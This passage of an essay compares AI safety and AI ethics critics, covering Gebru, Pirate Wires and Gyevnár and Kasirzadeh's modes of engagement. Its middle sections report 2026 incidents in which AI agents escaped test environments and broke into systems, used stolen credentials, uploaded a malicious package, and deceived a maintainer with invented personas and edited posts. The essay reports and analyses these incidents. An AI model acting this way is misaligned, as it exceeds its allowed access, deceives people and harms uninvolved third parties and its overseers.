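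"Misinformation" is therefore too harsh a word for the essay. Gebru exaggerated the makeup of the movement, got a date wrong and gave her own side of a contested story. Her weakest claims are broader ones that no single fact can refute. For example, she writes that "according to EAs, AGI is likely inevitable," as though the movement had one opinion, and cites no survey.

### Attacks on AI ethics researchers

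AI ethics researchers have faced the same kind of argument. Pirate Wires (2023), a publication friendly to the technology industry, attacked Gebru a week after she and her co-authors criticized the pause letter. It said she should have welcomed the letter and blamed her objections on "her enormous ego," claiming she objected because white men were getting attention that she thought belonged to her.

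Readers can check this against the statement that Gebru and her co-authors published. Four people signed it, so one person's ego is a poor explanation. They did not mention the race or sex of anyone behind the letter. Instead of a pause, they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them accountable for what their products put out. They also listed three present harms they said the letter ignored: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Several of these concerns were already in "Stochastic Parrots," which they had written more than two years before the letter appeared.

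Pirate Wires makes one fair point about consistency. Gebru accused the letter's organizers of fearmongering, but her own claim linking AGI to eugenics is also frightening. That is a reason to hold both claims to the same standard of evidence, but it does not show that either is false.

A reader could just as easily dismiss Pirate Wires because of its source. Its founder, Mike Solana, was an executive at Peter Thiel's investment firm, and Gebru had named Thiel in her Wired essay. A reader might reasonably keep that in mind, but the four signatures are a better answer to Pirate Wires.

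Gebru and colleagues at times make the same mistake. They introduced the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organization whose vision includes "radically enhanced posthumans," which has no bearing on whether a six-month pause was wise. They also objected that the letter listed eugenics as only "potentially catastrophic," although the letter included it among things that society had managed to stop.

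Some safety advocates make the more general accusation that AI ethics researchers attack AI safety because they are competing with it for status and funding. There is probably some truth in this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as partly a competition for money and attention, and both sides are competing. But the same test applies to this accusation as to the savior complex. Envy would not change the error rate of a face-analysis program, and a researcher who resents a rival's grant can still be right about what the rival has overlooked.

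### What can outsiders check now?

It matters less who gives a warning when people can test more of it for themselves. In the summer of 2026, several organizations disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, had attacked real computer systems during security tests.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the circumstances differed. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At Anthropic and Meta, mistakes had left tests connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had allowed internet access on purpose. In all of the cases, Martin said, nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

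AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

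Anthropic at first attributed its own incidents mainly to a misunderstanding, because its models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after a longer investigation. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the record with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

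Experts disagree about how surprising this is. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, sees it as an old problem, in which programs reach a goal by shortcuts their designers did not intend. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, adding that talk of "rogue" AI can hide the human decisions involved. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) makes the same objection to the word. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs a company that studies deceptive AI, is more alarmed. He said AI developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing such behavior, "and they still can't do it."

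Mitchell's explanation fits much of the evidence, but not all of it. The testers had switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. In some of AISI's runs, however, the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to finish the task properly.

The problem also appears outside hacking tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, apparently to make him change his mind.

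These events support part of Häggström's argument for fearing AI, the thesis that a capable system will seek resources whatever its final goal. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of secret data from a practice target. Along the way it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number and used a stranger's login details to enter a company's database, though no one had given it either aim.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop. OpenAI's agents looked more worrying because they shared stolen credentials on an improvised message board and rebuilt it after staff deleted it, but they were still working on tasks that people had set. To kill everyone, an AI would need far greater abilities and would have to overcome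 a determined effort to stop it. At AISI, one alert maintainer and a routine network alarm were enough to stop the AI, though AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases.

How far the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how likely they thought such incidents were beforehand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent. She thought incidents like these were 90 percent likely if AI was going to cause extinction and, like Mitchell, fairly likely (60 percent) if it was not. Her estimate should rise only to about 14 percent. If she had thought they were just 10 percent likely without extinction, her estimate should rise to 50 percent. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same report and react very differently.

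It is also unclear how many incidents remain undisclosed. Futrelle compared the summer's news to finding cockroaches, since one usually means more. Anthropic later ran an automated search of about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no further cases as serious as its four. That is reassuring, but the company was searching its own files, and its first, smaller search had missed one of the four. METR, an independent evaluator, is now investigating with access to the records and Anthropic's staff.

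Outsiders no longer have to rely entirely on the character of the people warning them. Anthropic has published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident, so a critic who thinks the company exaggerates can read it and point out where. GitHub, where AISI's agent tried to plant its code, has confirmed that the agent broke the site's rules.

### Four ways to deal with the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways that AI safety and AI ethics researchers treat each other. In one, "radical confrontation," people mainly try to discredit the other side. This often turns into personal attacks, and newcomers who expected a clear disagreement find hostility instead. People with mixed or uncertain views also tend to go unheard. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still see some value in confrontation. When critics do their research, they can expose assumptions and power that people in a field would prefer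 not to discuss, as Gebru did with the funding of AI safety.

"Disengagement" means refusing to discuss the conflict, for example by telling everyone to get back to the technical work. It avoids arguments but leaves caricatures unchallenged, such as the belief that every safety researcher is a committed longtermist or that AI ethics is only about biased algorithms.

In "compartmentalized coexistence," the two groups attend the same events and divide the work between them without asking how the parts fit together. Each side can then mention the other's concerns for appearance's sake without changing its own research.

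Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor "critical bridging," in which people state plainly where they cannot agree and work together where they can. They suggest organized debates, tests that both fields design, and joint attempts to find a system's weaknesses. They would start with shared problems rather than try to merge the two communities or their values.

They have shown that shared problems exist, but not that bridging gets better results than the other three modes. They also concede that they may underrate confrontation when a compromise would mainly help companies look responsible. A critic who believes AI companies are using safety research to look responsible has a reason to refuse the invitation.

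The 2026 incidents would be a good place for the two fields to work together. Safety researchers want to know why a model attacked a stranger and how to prevent another attack. Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2023 that accountability belongs "not with the artifacts but with their builders," and Martin, who comes from computer security, now says much the same about agents. The software maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a safety test. Working out what the testers owed him, and what would have protected him, would take people from both fields.
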